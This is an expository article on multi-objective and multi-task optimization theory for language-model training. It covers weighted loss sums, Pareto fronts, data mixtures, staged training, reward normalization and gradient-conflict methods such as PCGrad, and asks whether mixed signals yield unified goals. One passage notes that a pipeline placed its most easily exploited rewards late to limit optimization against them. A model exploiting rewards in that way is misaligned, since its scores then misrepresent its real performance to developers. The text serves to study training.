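# Multi-objective and multi-task optimization theory applied to mixed AI training signals

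## How many training signals reach one network

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of mathematics that studies how to choose a solution by several measures at once, such as a bridge design that should be both light and strong. Multi-task learning applies the same idea to a machine-learning model that has several tasks. Both apply to large language models because developers train one network on many kinds of feedback: text to predict, answers to imitate, human preferences, automatic checks of mathematics and code, and rules about safety.

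A language model is a neural network, a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion. Given a text, a model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the parameters to lower a loss, which measures error, or to raise a reward, which measures success. A training signal is any loss or reward whose gradient changes the parameters. Mixed training means training one network on several signals, at the same time or one after another.

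### From text prediction to specialists

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training process for six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. In pretraining, the longest stage, the team trained that model to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. The training signal, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. In mid-training, the team used the same loss on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, with a larger share of long documents, reasoning and records of models using tools.

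Supervised fine-tuning, or training on demonstrations, also uses the next-token loss, but the text is now an example of a good response, and only the response's tokens count toward the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Its 9.01 million demonstrations contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion contribute to the loss after the team masks out user messages and tool outputs. Other language models wrote many of these demonstrations, which makes the stage a form of distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the relationship between the two losses. When single tokens sampled from the teacher replace its full set of probabilities, the distillation loss becomes the ordinary loss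 on demonstrations, apart from a term that the student cannot affect. A student can match its teacher and still be wrong. The K2 Team first trained on all its demonstrations without filtering for correctness, and replayed the correct ones only in a final phase.

In reinforcement learning, the network generates answers and a separate procedure scores them. A unit test's score has no gradient, so the algorithm has to construct one. *K2-Horizon* describes a version in which the network generates a group of answers to each prompt, sixteen for reasoning problems. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the parameters to make answers that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every answer in a group has the same score, the comparison provides no training signal,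 so the team drops the group.

The scores come from different sources. Verifiable rewards come from checks that a program can run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model, lists typical ones: a program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, another tests whether a response follows a formatting instruction, and code is rewarded only if it passes every test case. For the many qualities that a program can't check, developers collect comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from people's comparisons and then scores new answers. Direct preference optimization, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarizes it, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. Safety is often scored in a similar way. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes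 a judging model that scores both helpfulness and safety against written rubrics. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the network being trained as its own judge. Reinforcement learning also trains the network's judgments, so the same parameters receive one signal for answering and another for grading.

Some developers then train separate copies of the model as specialists and combine them into one network. The K2 Team trained five specialists, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their parameters arithmetically in a few minutes. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage trained twelve, including one for human preference and one for safety, and used them as teachers for a single student model. The student writes an answer, and at each token the loss measures how far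 the student's probabilities are from those of the teacher for that kind of prompt. A preference score or safety rubric used to train a teacher therefore shapes the student without being applied to the student's own answers.

### Objectives, gradients and the Pareto front

Suppose K signals act on a network with parameters θ. Writing each as a loss (a reward becomes a loss with a minus sign in front) gives the objective vector L(θ) = (L₁(θ), …, L_K(θ)). A vector has no lowest value in general, because one setting of the parameters may do better on mathematics and another on conversation. Scalarization turns the vector into one number to optimize. Its simplest form, linear scalarization, is the weighted sum w₁L₁ + … + w_KL_K, with positive weights that add up to one. A gradient step on that sum is

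θ ← θ − η (w₁∇L₁(θ) + … + w_K∇L_K(θ)),

where ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which loss i rises fastest and η is the step size.

Pareto optimality describes good compromises without choosing any weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) defines it in terms of dominance. One setting of the parameters dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss values that Pareto-optimal settings reach. Any global minimum of a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights lies on the front, because a setting that dominated it would have a lower sum. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), every point on the front also minimizes some weighted sum, but this does not hold in general.

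A one-parameter example illustrates all of this. Let L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (θ − 1)², which are lowest at θ = 0 and θ = 1 respectively. With weights w and 1 − w, the slope of the weighted sum is 2wθ + 2(1 − w)(θ − 1) = 2θ − 2(1 − w), which is zero at θ = 1 − w. At that point, L₁ = (1 − w)² and L₂ = w².

| Weight w on L₁ | Best θ | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 9/16 |
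| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With L₁ on the horizontal axis and L₂ on the vertical, the front starts at (0, 1), drops steeply, passes through (1/4, 1/4) and flattens out toward (1, 0). It bows toward the origin, where both losses would be zero, but no value of θ reaches that point. The slope at each point is −w/(1 − w), so the weights set the rate at which one loss rises as the other falls. At w = 3/4, a small further reduction in L₁ raises L₂ by three times as much.

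For any θ outside the range from 0 to 1, both losses can be lowered at once. At θ = 2, for example, the losses are 4 and 1, and decreasing θ slightly lowers both. Inside the range, the two slopes have opposite signs, so a small step that improves one loss worsens the other. This is the one-parameter case of gradient conflict, in which two gradients have a negative inner product. The gradients therefore conflict at every compromise on this front, including the best one for any given pair of weights. At that best point, neither slope is zero, but the weighted slopes, 2w(1 − w) and −2w(1 − w), cancel.

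### A data mixture is already a choice of weights

Few developers write down a weighted sum over all their data. They decide how much of each kind to include, which comes to nearly the same thing. Suppose that each training example comes from task i with probability wᵢ. The expected loss on the next example is the probability of each task times the average loss on that task, added up over tasks:

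P(task 1) · L₁ + … + P(task K) · L_K = w₁L₁ + … + w_KL_K.

Xin and colleagues apply this identity. To give French a weight of 0.3 in a translation model, they fill 30% of the average training batch with French.

Candidate mixtures can weight the same signals very differently. One mixture in *K2-Horizon* gave 36.8% of tokens to web text and 4.1% to demonstrations and similar data, while another gave them 23.0% and 13.1%. In test models with 1.5 billion parameters, the demonstration-heavy mixture had the better average over 13 benchmarks, 40.5 against 36.6. The team then extrapolated from small runs to a model with 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. This predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do better, 57.4 against 55.1, and the team adopted it. The reversal is a forecast, but if it is right, the best weights for a group of signals depend on the size of the network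 and the length of training.

A training signal's apparent weight also depends on whether samples or tokens are counted. In the demonstrations that Chang and colleagues used, mathematics and coding-agent records make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the tokens that enter the loss, because they are long. When the loss is averaged over tokens, the token share is closer to their real weight. The K2 Team's reinforcement learning first averages over the tokens within each answer, so a long answer counts no more than a short one.

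The identity between data proportions and loss weights holds for the expected loss at given parameters, but a training run also depends on which data the network sees. Raising a domain's share of the data shows the network more text from that domain and gives a less noisy estimate of its gradient, whereas raising its weight only multiplies the estimate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated the two effects using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics without changing the data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. In the middle of the range they tested, changing the weights gave better pairs of scores than changing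 the proportions did.

### Same answer, different prompts, or one after another

The weighted sum does not show whether signals score the same answer or different ones. *Thomson* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports, in which separate rewards score the same report for relevance, factual accuracy and style. If flowing prose leaves less room for facts, a larger network does not remove the trade-off, because a single text still has to satisfy all the rewards.

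Combining scores on one answer also makes a rising reward harder to interpret. For its office-work specialist, the K2 Team subtracted a penalty of up to 0.3 from the task score when the model made malformed or repeated tool calls. Over training, the combined reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the increase in combined reward therefore came from avoiding penalties. Most of that gain came early, as the share of attempts with an invalid call fell from 32.2% to almost zero, with nearly all of the drop within 30 steps.

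When different prompts have different rewards, no single answer has to satisfy both rewards. For example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, while a judging model scores a conversation. The network can in principle give each kind of prompt the response its own reward favors. Conflict arises only because the same parameters produce both responses, and how much arises is an empirical question. The K2 Team trained its specialists separately, partly out of concern that joint training would improve some domains at the expense of others.

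Scaling a reward has different effects in these two cases. Because the K2 Team's algorithm divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers, multiplying every reward on coding prompts by ten leaves the gradient unchanged. The influence of coding then depends largely on how many coding prompts there are and how often their answers differ in score. When two rewards are added together on one answer, multiplying one of them by ten changes which answers score above the mean.

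Signals can also arrive in sequence. Chang and colleagues trained a model in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's parameters. The model learned first from demonstrations, then from rewards for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then from three kinds of tool-use tasks, and finally from RLHF. They placed the most easily exploited rewards toward the end to shorten the time spent optimizing against them. They note that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters.

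The one-parameter example shows why. If we train on L₁ alone until θ = 0 and then on L₂ alone, θ equals 1 − (1 − 2η)ᵗ after t steps of size η in the second stage. For small η, it therefore moves along the whole front from one end to the other. Stopping after t steps gives the same result as a weight of (1 − 2η)ᵗ on L₁, so the length of the second stage acts as the weight, and a long enough second stage erases the effect of the first.

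Real networks can come close to that. Li and colleagues trained two copies of their model on the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, in opposite orders. The copy trained on mathematics last finished at 36.62 on GSM8K and 29.45 on MMLU. The other copy lost 17.74 points on GSM8K during its second stage and finished at 0.76 on GSM8K and 31.78 on MMLU. The Amazon recipe caused far smaller losses. Its model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 at the end, while its score on a test of following instructions over several turns rose from 55.8 to 65.8 during stages that did not target that skill.

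Most pipelines use more than one of these arrangements. The largest K2 model was trained in sequential stages, several of its specialists trained on prompts with different graders, and three of them trained on the sum of penalties and task scores for the same answer.

### Performance and goals

Every quantity discussed so far measures performance, either as a loss on some body of text or as a reward on some set of prompts. Pareto optimality is a relation between these measurements. A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that a model's behavior is organized to bring about across situations, including ones that were not in its training.

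The K2 Team's reward for factual questions shows the gap between predicting a model's performance and predicting its goals. On a question that has an answer, a correct reply scores 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer 0.25. On a question that has none, declining scores 1 and any attempt 0. If a question clearly has an answer, replying has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above one in four, and optimization theory can predict that a model will decline more often if the team raises the 0.25. But a model whose behavior is organized around telling the truth could produce the same replies as one with a habit triggered by text that looks like a quiz question. The two would differ only where the reward never applied. This raises the question of which of the theory's predictions about mixed training concern performance and which concern goals. One question about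 goals is whether training on many signals leaves a model with a unified goal, meaning a single ranking of outcomes that accounts for its choices across contexts.

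## The view that a mixture of signals is one weighted objective

In the simplest view of mixed training, the signals are parts of one objective, and training is ordinary optimization of a single number. The case for this view is mostly mathematical. It also leads most directly to a claim about goals, because an objective that trades signals off at fixed rates resembles a single ranking of outcomes.

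### One number, one gradient

The argument starts from the rule that the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A developer can compute each signal's gradient separately and add them up, or compute the gradient of the sum directly, and the parameters change in the same way. The number of signals can't be recovered from the update. For example, two signals with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1), each weighted by one half, give the same update direction as one signal with gradient (2, 0).

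The same holds for the basic form of reinforcement learning, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. If the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient of the expected reward is the weighted sum of the gradients for each reward. Practical algorithms often break this additivity, many of them by clipping their updates, which limits how far one step can change an answer's probability. Lu and colleagues set the limits so high that clipping almost never applied.

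Another departure comes from rescaling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales each answer's score by the mean and standard deviation of its group, as the K2 Team's algorithm does. When there are several rewards, GRPO adds up each answer's weighted rewards and then rescales the sum, according to *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026). *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two answers to the same prompt with equal weighted sums therefore have the same effect on training, however different their individual rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a point of reward count for more on some prompts than on others, but it does not change the relative weights of the rewards within a prompt.

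That is not true of every algorithm. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose answer A passes only the accuracy test, answers B and C pass only the format test, and answer D passes neither. With equal weights the sums are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO scores A, B and C the same. Under the GDPO rule, A scores 0.73 while B and C score 0.42, before a final rescaling across the batch. Accuracy counts for more here because fewer answers achieved it, but format would count for more on a prompt where it was the rarer success.

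### From weights to the Pareto front, and back

If training does minimize a fixed weighted sum, the result is an efficient compromise. Suppose that θ* minimizes the sum, that every weight is positive, and that some other setting θ′ dominates θ*. Then Lᵢ(θ′) ≤ Lᵢ(θ*) for every i, and Lⱼ(θ′) < Lⱼ(θ*) for at least one j. Multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up:

w₁L₁(θ′) + … + w_KL_K(θ′) < w₁L₁(θ*) + … + w_KL_K(θ*).

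This contradicts the assumption that θ* has the lowest sum, so nothing dominates θ*, and θ* is Pareto optimal.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the losses or the design of the network, but it requires every weight to be positive. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) notes that if some weights are zero, the minimizer is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting is better on every loss at once. The proof also applies to a global minimum, which nobody can confirm for a large network, and it covers training losses, not benchmark scores or losses on unseen data.

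Conversely, if the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal compromise minimizes some weighted sum. The reason is geometric. Let A be the set of loss vectors that some setting of the parameters matches or beats on every loss. If θ achieves one vector and θ′ another, then by convexity a setting partway between θ and θ′ does at least as well on every loss as the corresponding average of the two vectors. A therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so A is convex. A Pareto-optimal loss vector P lies on the boundary of A, because otherwise some setting could improve on every loss at once.

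By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every boundary point of a convex set lies on a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that has the whole set on one side. The equation of the hyperplane through P gives weights for which w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K is at least as large for every vector z in A as it is for P. No weight can be negative, because A contains vectors with arbitrarily large losses, and a negative weight would give some of them a smaller sum than P. P therefore minimizes the weighted sum.

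In the one-parameter example of the previous section, the line L₁ + L₂ = 1/2 touches the front only at (1/4, 1/4), so equal weights select that point. Selecting the endpoint (0, 1) requires a weight of zero on L₂.

### Compromises that no weights select

Without convexity, the converse fails even in small problems. Suppose a developer has three candidate models, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two tests where higher is better. The model with (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, since each of the others is worse on one test. With weights w and 1 − w, the three weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme models always scores at least 5, and no weighting selects the balanced one. If the balanced model scored (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

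Networks have adjustable parameters rather than three options, and here a fact about gradients can mislead. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a setting Pareto stationary if some set of weights makes the weighted gradients cancel. Every Pareto-optimal setting has this property when the losses are differentiable, so every compromise seems to come with its own weights. But gradients also cancel at a maximum. Take two losses that flatten out far from their targets:

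L₁ = 1 − exp(−(θ − 1)²) and L₂ = 1 − exp(−(θ + 1)²).

At θ = 0 both losses are 0.63, and moving in either direction makes one of them worse. The weighted gradients cancel there only if the weights are equal, and in that case θ = 0 is a local maximum of the average loss. The minima, where the average is 0.49, lie near θ = 0.96 and θ = −0.96. Gradient descent that starts close to the compromise at θ = 0 moves away from it and ends up fitting mostly one signal.

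Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that something similar happens in a class of neural networks. These networks are linear, with one hidden layer that all k tasks share and a separate output for each. The tasks have the same inputs, and the loss is squared error. A network with at least k hidden units can do as well as possible on every task at once, so the theorem concerns narrower layers.

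With a single hidden unit, the network can keep only one direction from the data, given by a vector s of length one. If ŷᵢ is the best linear prediction for task i, the network captures (ŷᵢ · s)² of it, and capturing more lowers the loss. As s varies, the list of inner products ŷᵢ · s traces the surface of an ellipsoid. Squaring removes the signs, which moves all the pieces of that surface into the same region, where they can overlap. With k tasks there are 2ᵏ patterns of signs, but reversing every sign gives the same piece after squaring, so the feasible region is a union of 2ᵏ⁻¹ surfaces. The count is the same for a layer with k − 1 units.

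A weighted sum can select a point on a surface only if its weights are proportional to the surface's gradient there. Where two surfaces cross, the same weights would have to be proportional to both gradients, so no weighted sum can select the crossing point if the gradients point in different directions. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement. It is a property of the surfaces of achievable losses, unlike gradient conflict, which concerns directions in parameter space.

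Three tasks are enough to show the effect. Suppose the three best predictions are vectors of length one, with an inner product of −0.2 between each pair. Some direction s has inner products of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6 with them, so it captures 36% of each task, and no direction does better on one task without doing worse on another. Other directions also capture 36% of each task, with the minus sign on a different task, so three surfaces cross at this point. With equal weights, a direction that captures 80%, 20% and 20% is better because it averages 40%. The best achievable weighted average is a convex function of the weights, and by symmetry it is lowest, at 40%, when the weights are equal. The balanced solution averages 36% under any weights, so no weights select it.

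Hu and colleagues also found conditions under which weighted sums can reach the whole front. For a single hidden unit, it must be possible to flip the signs of some predictions so that no pair has a negative inner product. The example above fails this test, because flipping one vector makes two of the three inner products positive but leaves the third negative. For k − 1 units, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The conditions are sufficient in general, but the proof that they are necessary needs some technical assumptions about the front, except with three tasks.

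If the predictions are drawn at random from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, the probability of meeting the single-unit condition falls roughly as 2 to the power of −k², up to a constant in the exponent. Hu and colleagues conclude that the conditions generally fail in practice. That seems too quick for related tasks, whose predictions are more likely to be positively correlated than random ones. Still, they found a failure in real data when they trained one-unit networks to predict three torques from a data set of robot-arm movements, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving most of the balanced middle empty. Some specialized multi-task optimizers did reach the middle.

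It is uncertain how far this result carries over to language models. The theorem covers linear networks at two extreme widths, with the same inputs for every task, whereas a language model is nonlinear and many of its training signals apply to different prompts. The theorem does show that in some neural networks, weighted sums cannot reach every efficient compromise.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose keeping two trained networks and choosing between them at random on each use, with probabilities t and 1 − t. The expected loss on each task is then the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by those probabilities. Including such mixtures makes the front convex, so the hyperplane argument applies again. In the three-model example, a coin flip between the extremes has an expected score of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both tests.

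This remedy balances the scores only on average. Each single use still scores 10 on one test and 0 on the other, which may be unacceptable if one of the tests is for safety. Maximizing the weighted score also doesn't favor the coin flip, because at w = 1/2 both extremes and all mixtures of them have the same weighted score of 5.

### Other ways to choose a compromise

A developer who wants balance can change the formula instead of the weights. Tchebycheff scalarization minimizes the worst weighted shortfall:

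minimize over θ: maxᵢ λᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − zᵢ),

where λᵢ is the weight on loss i and zᵢ is an ideal value for it, at or slightly below the lowest achievable one. Lin and colleagues restate a classical theorem that a setting is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it solves this problem for some choice of weights. The theorem needs no convexity, so this method can reach the hollow parts of a front.

Its drawback is that the maximum has a kink wherever two objectives tie for worst, and balanced solutions lie on such ties. Gradient methods tend to oscillate there. For convex losses, getting within ε of the optimum can take on the order of 1/ε² steps, against 1/ε for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with

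μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − zᵢ)/μ),

which exceeds it by at most μ log K. The gradient of this expression is again a weighted sum of the signals' gradients, but the weight on each signal grows with its shortfall. Such formulas do not always fit existing training algorithms. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failed attempt to put one into PPO, a common algorithm with clipped updates. The transformed quantity was no longer a valid measure of how much better an action was than average, which PPO requires.

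Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by importance. It first finds the lowest achievable L₁, then the lowest L₂ among the settings that achieve it:

minimize L₂(θ) subject to L₁(θ) = min L₁.

A tiny gain in the first objective outweighs any loss in the second. With noisy, continuous losses exact ties are rare, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. A constraint is more practical:

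minimize L₁(θ) subject to L₂(θ) ≤ c,

where c is the highest acceptable value of L₂. If the limit is not binding, L₂ has no influence at all. If it is binding and the problem is convex, the solution generally also minimizes L₁ + mL₂ for some multiplier m, but the developer does not choose m, which depends on how costly the limit is to meet.

The table applies these rules to the three candidate models.

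| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 5 | 5 | 4 | Either extreme |
| Smallest worst shortfall from 10, with weights of 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | (4, 4) |
| Highest first score, with the second as a tie-breaker | 10 | 0 | 4 | (10, 0) |
| Highest first score among models with at least 3 on the second | Excluded | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that weighted sums are the wrong tool for values that should not compensate for each other, and calls for lexicographic or constrained optimization where a priority is meant to be absolute. The criticism is fair for moderate weights, but a large enough weight can give the same choices as an absolute priority. If two scores range from 0 to 1 and the more important one can differ only in steps of 0.01, any weight on it more than 100 times the other's gives the lexicographic choice.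 It is harder to know in advance whether a weight is large enough.

All of these rules except the strict lexicographic one can give the optimizer a single number or a close approximation to it. The argument from the sum of gradients proves that a weighted sum is one objective, but it doesn't prove that an objective must have fixed weights to count as one. For example, minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses, a method that *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022) uses as a baseline, gives each loss's gradient a weight of 1/Lᵢ. Reducing one loss from 2 to 1 then lowers the objective by the same amount as reducing another from 0.2 to 0.1.

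### Changing weights and successive stages

Many methods change the weights during training. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) lists methods that set weights from recent changes in each loss, learn them along with the parameters, or draw them at random at every step. Random weights from a fixed distribution still give a fixed weighted sum of the losses on average, but weights that depend on the state of training may not.

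Sometimes such a method does minimize a single function, though not a weighted sum. Li and colleagues propose a rule that weights each domain by one over the square root of its current loss. Without their smoothing and normalization, this gives the gradient of a sum of square roots, because the derivative of 2√L is L′/√L. When they applied the rule to the mixture of knowledge and mathematics described earlier, the relative weight on mathematics settled at an average of 2.30. On MMLU, the model matched the run that used a fixed weight of two, and on GSM8K it scored 1.2 points higher. In this case, a fixed weighted sum approximated the adaptive rule well.

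In other cases there is no underlying function. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proves this for a rule that weights a helper signal by how closely its gradient agrees with the main one. In the counterexample, the main loss has slope a to the right everywhere, and the helper has the same slope inside one unit square and is flat elsewhere. Between the same two points, the slopes add up to 2a along a path that goes up and then right, avoiding the square, but to 3a along a path that goes right and then up, crossing it. If the updates followed the gradient of some function, both totals would equal the change in that function between the endpoints, so they would be the same.

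Lu and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using gradient-dependent weights on rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With GRPO, the model's Pareto-optimal checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer. The best of three fixed weightings reached the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. Because only three fixed weightings were tested, another might have done as well as the gradient-dependent weights.

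Training in stages raises a similar problem. In the one-parameter example, stopping the second stage at any point gave the same result as some fixed weight, but only because there was a single path between the two optima. With two parameters, let L₁ = x² + y² and L₂ = (x − 1)² + 10(y − 1)². The first stage trains on L₁ until both parameters are zero, and the second trains on L₂ in very small steps. Since y moves ten times as fast as x at first, y reaches 0.999 by the time x = 0.5, where L₁ = 1.25 and L₂ = 0.250. Minimizing 0.44L₁ + 0.56L₂ instead gives L₁ = 1.17 and L₂ = 0.247, both lower. The staged run therefore stopped at a dominated point, which does not minimize the weighted sum for any positive weights.

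Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified language model that trains first on preference pairs and then on demonstrations. For some data sets, the weighted sum of the two losses stays a constant amount above its minimum, whatever the weights and however long the stages last. They propose choosing the kind of data at random at each step, so that each step optimizes the weighted sum in expectation.

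The theorem shows that such data exist but not how common they are. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a 135-million-parameter model trained on preferences in stages ranked only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs differently from one trained on the pooled preferences, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference objectives in sequence and found that later stages could worsen, improve or leave unchanged its performance on earlier objectives, depending on the order of the objectives and how they were related.

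Training in stages can also do better than training with fixed weights. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained translation models on 40.9 million English–French examples and 0.6 million English–Romanian ones. Starting with French alone and then mixing in Romanian produced combinations of validation losses that none of the fixed mixtures they tried reached. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to two effects. Learning French first gave the models a better starting point for Romanian, and keeping the second stage short allowed a higher share of Romanian examples without overfitting, which made learning from those examples more efficient. The result is consistent with the Pareto proof, because the proof covers only the losses being minimized, and the staged models did worse on the Romanian training data.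 The advantage disappeared when both languages had plenty of data, as with French and Chinese.

### What the view predicts about goals

If a model optimized one weighted sum, it would trade the signals off at a constant rate. Suppose a reward gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 3. A model that had adopted this objective would give up one point of safety only for more than three points of helpfulness, whether the prompt was about medicine or software. A researcher could therefore estimate the rate from the model's choices in one setting and use it to predict its choices in another. Of the view's predictions, this one comes closest to describing a unified goal, though a fixed exchange rate may not amount to a goal.

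The mathematics does not establish this prediction. The weights are part of the training procedure, and the proofs concern the losses that the procedure reaches. When signals score different prompts, the weights affect how training divides the network's capacity, but the model never has to choose between the signals in a single answer. Even when several rewards score the same answer, a model could learn separate habits that earn a high total on the training prompts but imply quite different exchange rates on other prompts. The inference from one objective in training to one exchange rate in the model can be tested only by examining the choices that trained models make.

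## The view that conflicting gradients make signals damage each other

When several signals share one weighted objective, an update can lower the total loss while raising the loss for one of them. Suppose two signals have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1) at the current parameters. These gradients conflict because their inner product, −2, is negative. Their unweighted sum is d = (−1, 1). The step θ ← θ − ηd changes loss i by about −η(gᵢ · d), so it lowers the second loss by about 3η but raises the first by about η.

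On this view, such steps are a major cause of interference, and training should go better if the algorithm examines each signal's gradient separately. Algorithms that do this, called specialized multi-task optimizers, combine the gradients by a rule other than a fixed weighted sum.

### How one step can undo another

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for this view in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They accept that conflict alone does no harm, because a small step along the sum still lowers the total loss, by 2η in the example. They argue that damage occurs when three conditions coincide: the gradients conflict, one of them is much larger and so determines the direction of the sum, and the loss surface has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step.

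Curvature matters because the slope predicts the effect of a step only over a short distance. To second order,

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η|g|² + ½η² gᵀHg,

where L is the total loss, g its gradient and H the matrix of its second derivatives. In the example |g|² = 2, so if the curvature along g is h, the last term is η²h. With η = 0.1 and h = 30, the slope predicts that the total will fall by 0.2, but it actually rises by 0.1. The signal with the larger gradient gains less than its slope suggests, and the other signal may lose more. Yu and colleagues built a two-parameter problem with steep, curved valleys, in which Adam, a standard optimizer, stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

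### Algorithms that recombine the gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted to deep networks, looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

minimize |α₁g₁ + … + α_Kg_K|² subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_K = 1.

The resulting vector d is the update. In the example, the average is (3α₁ − 2, 1 − α₁). Its squared length, 10α₁² − 14α₁ + 5, is lowest at α₁ = 0.7, so d = (0.1, 0.3). This update helps both signals because d is the closest point to the origin among all the weighted averages. Moving from d toward any gᵢ cannot make the vector shorter, which implies gᵢ · d ≥ |d|².

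PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ,

which is at right angles to gⱼ. It goes through the other tasks in random order, does the same for every gradient and adds up the results. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. Here g₁ becomes (1, 0) + (2/5)(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), g₂ becomes (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1), and their sum is (0.2, 1.4). In simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points.

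Their theorem about when a PCGrad step beats a plain one is narrower than the idea behind it. Let ℓ be a lower bound on the curvature along the summed gradient, M an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, and φ the angle between the two gradients. Besides sufficient conflict, the theorem requires a step size of at least 2/(ℓ − ξM), where

ξ = (1 − cos²φ) |g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|².

For the two gradients above, ξ = 1. Since ℓ cannot exceed M, no step size meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply. The gradients have to be closer to opposite. For example, replacing g₂ with (−2, 0.2) lowers ξ to about 0.09. Even then, the step size must be at least 2/ℓ, and on a surface with constant curvature, an ordinary gradient descent step that long does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with gradient descent whose steps are already too long, a problem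 that a smaller step size would also fix.

CAGrad, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays near the average gradient g₀ and looks there for the update that does most for the signal it helps least:

maximize over d: minᵢ gᵢ · d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

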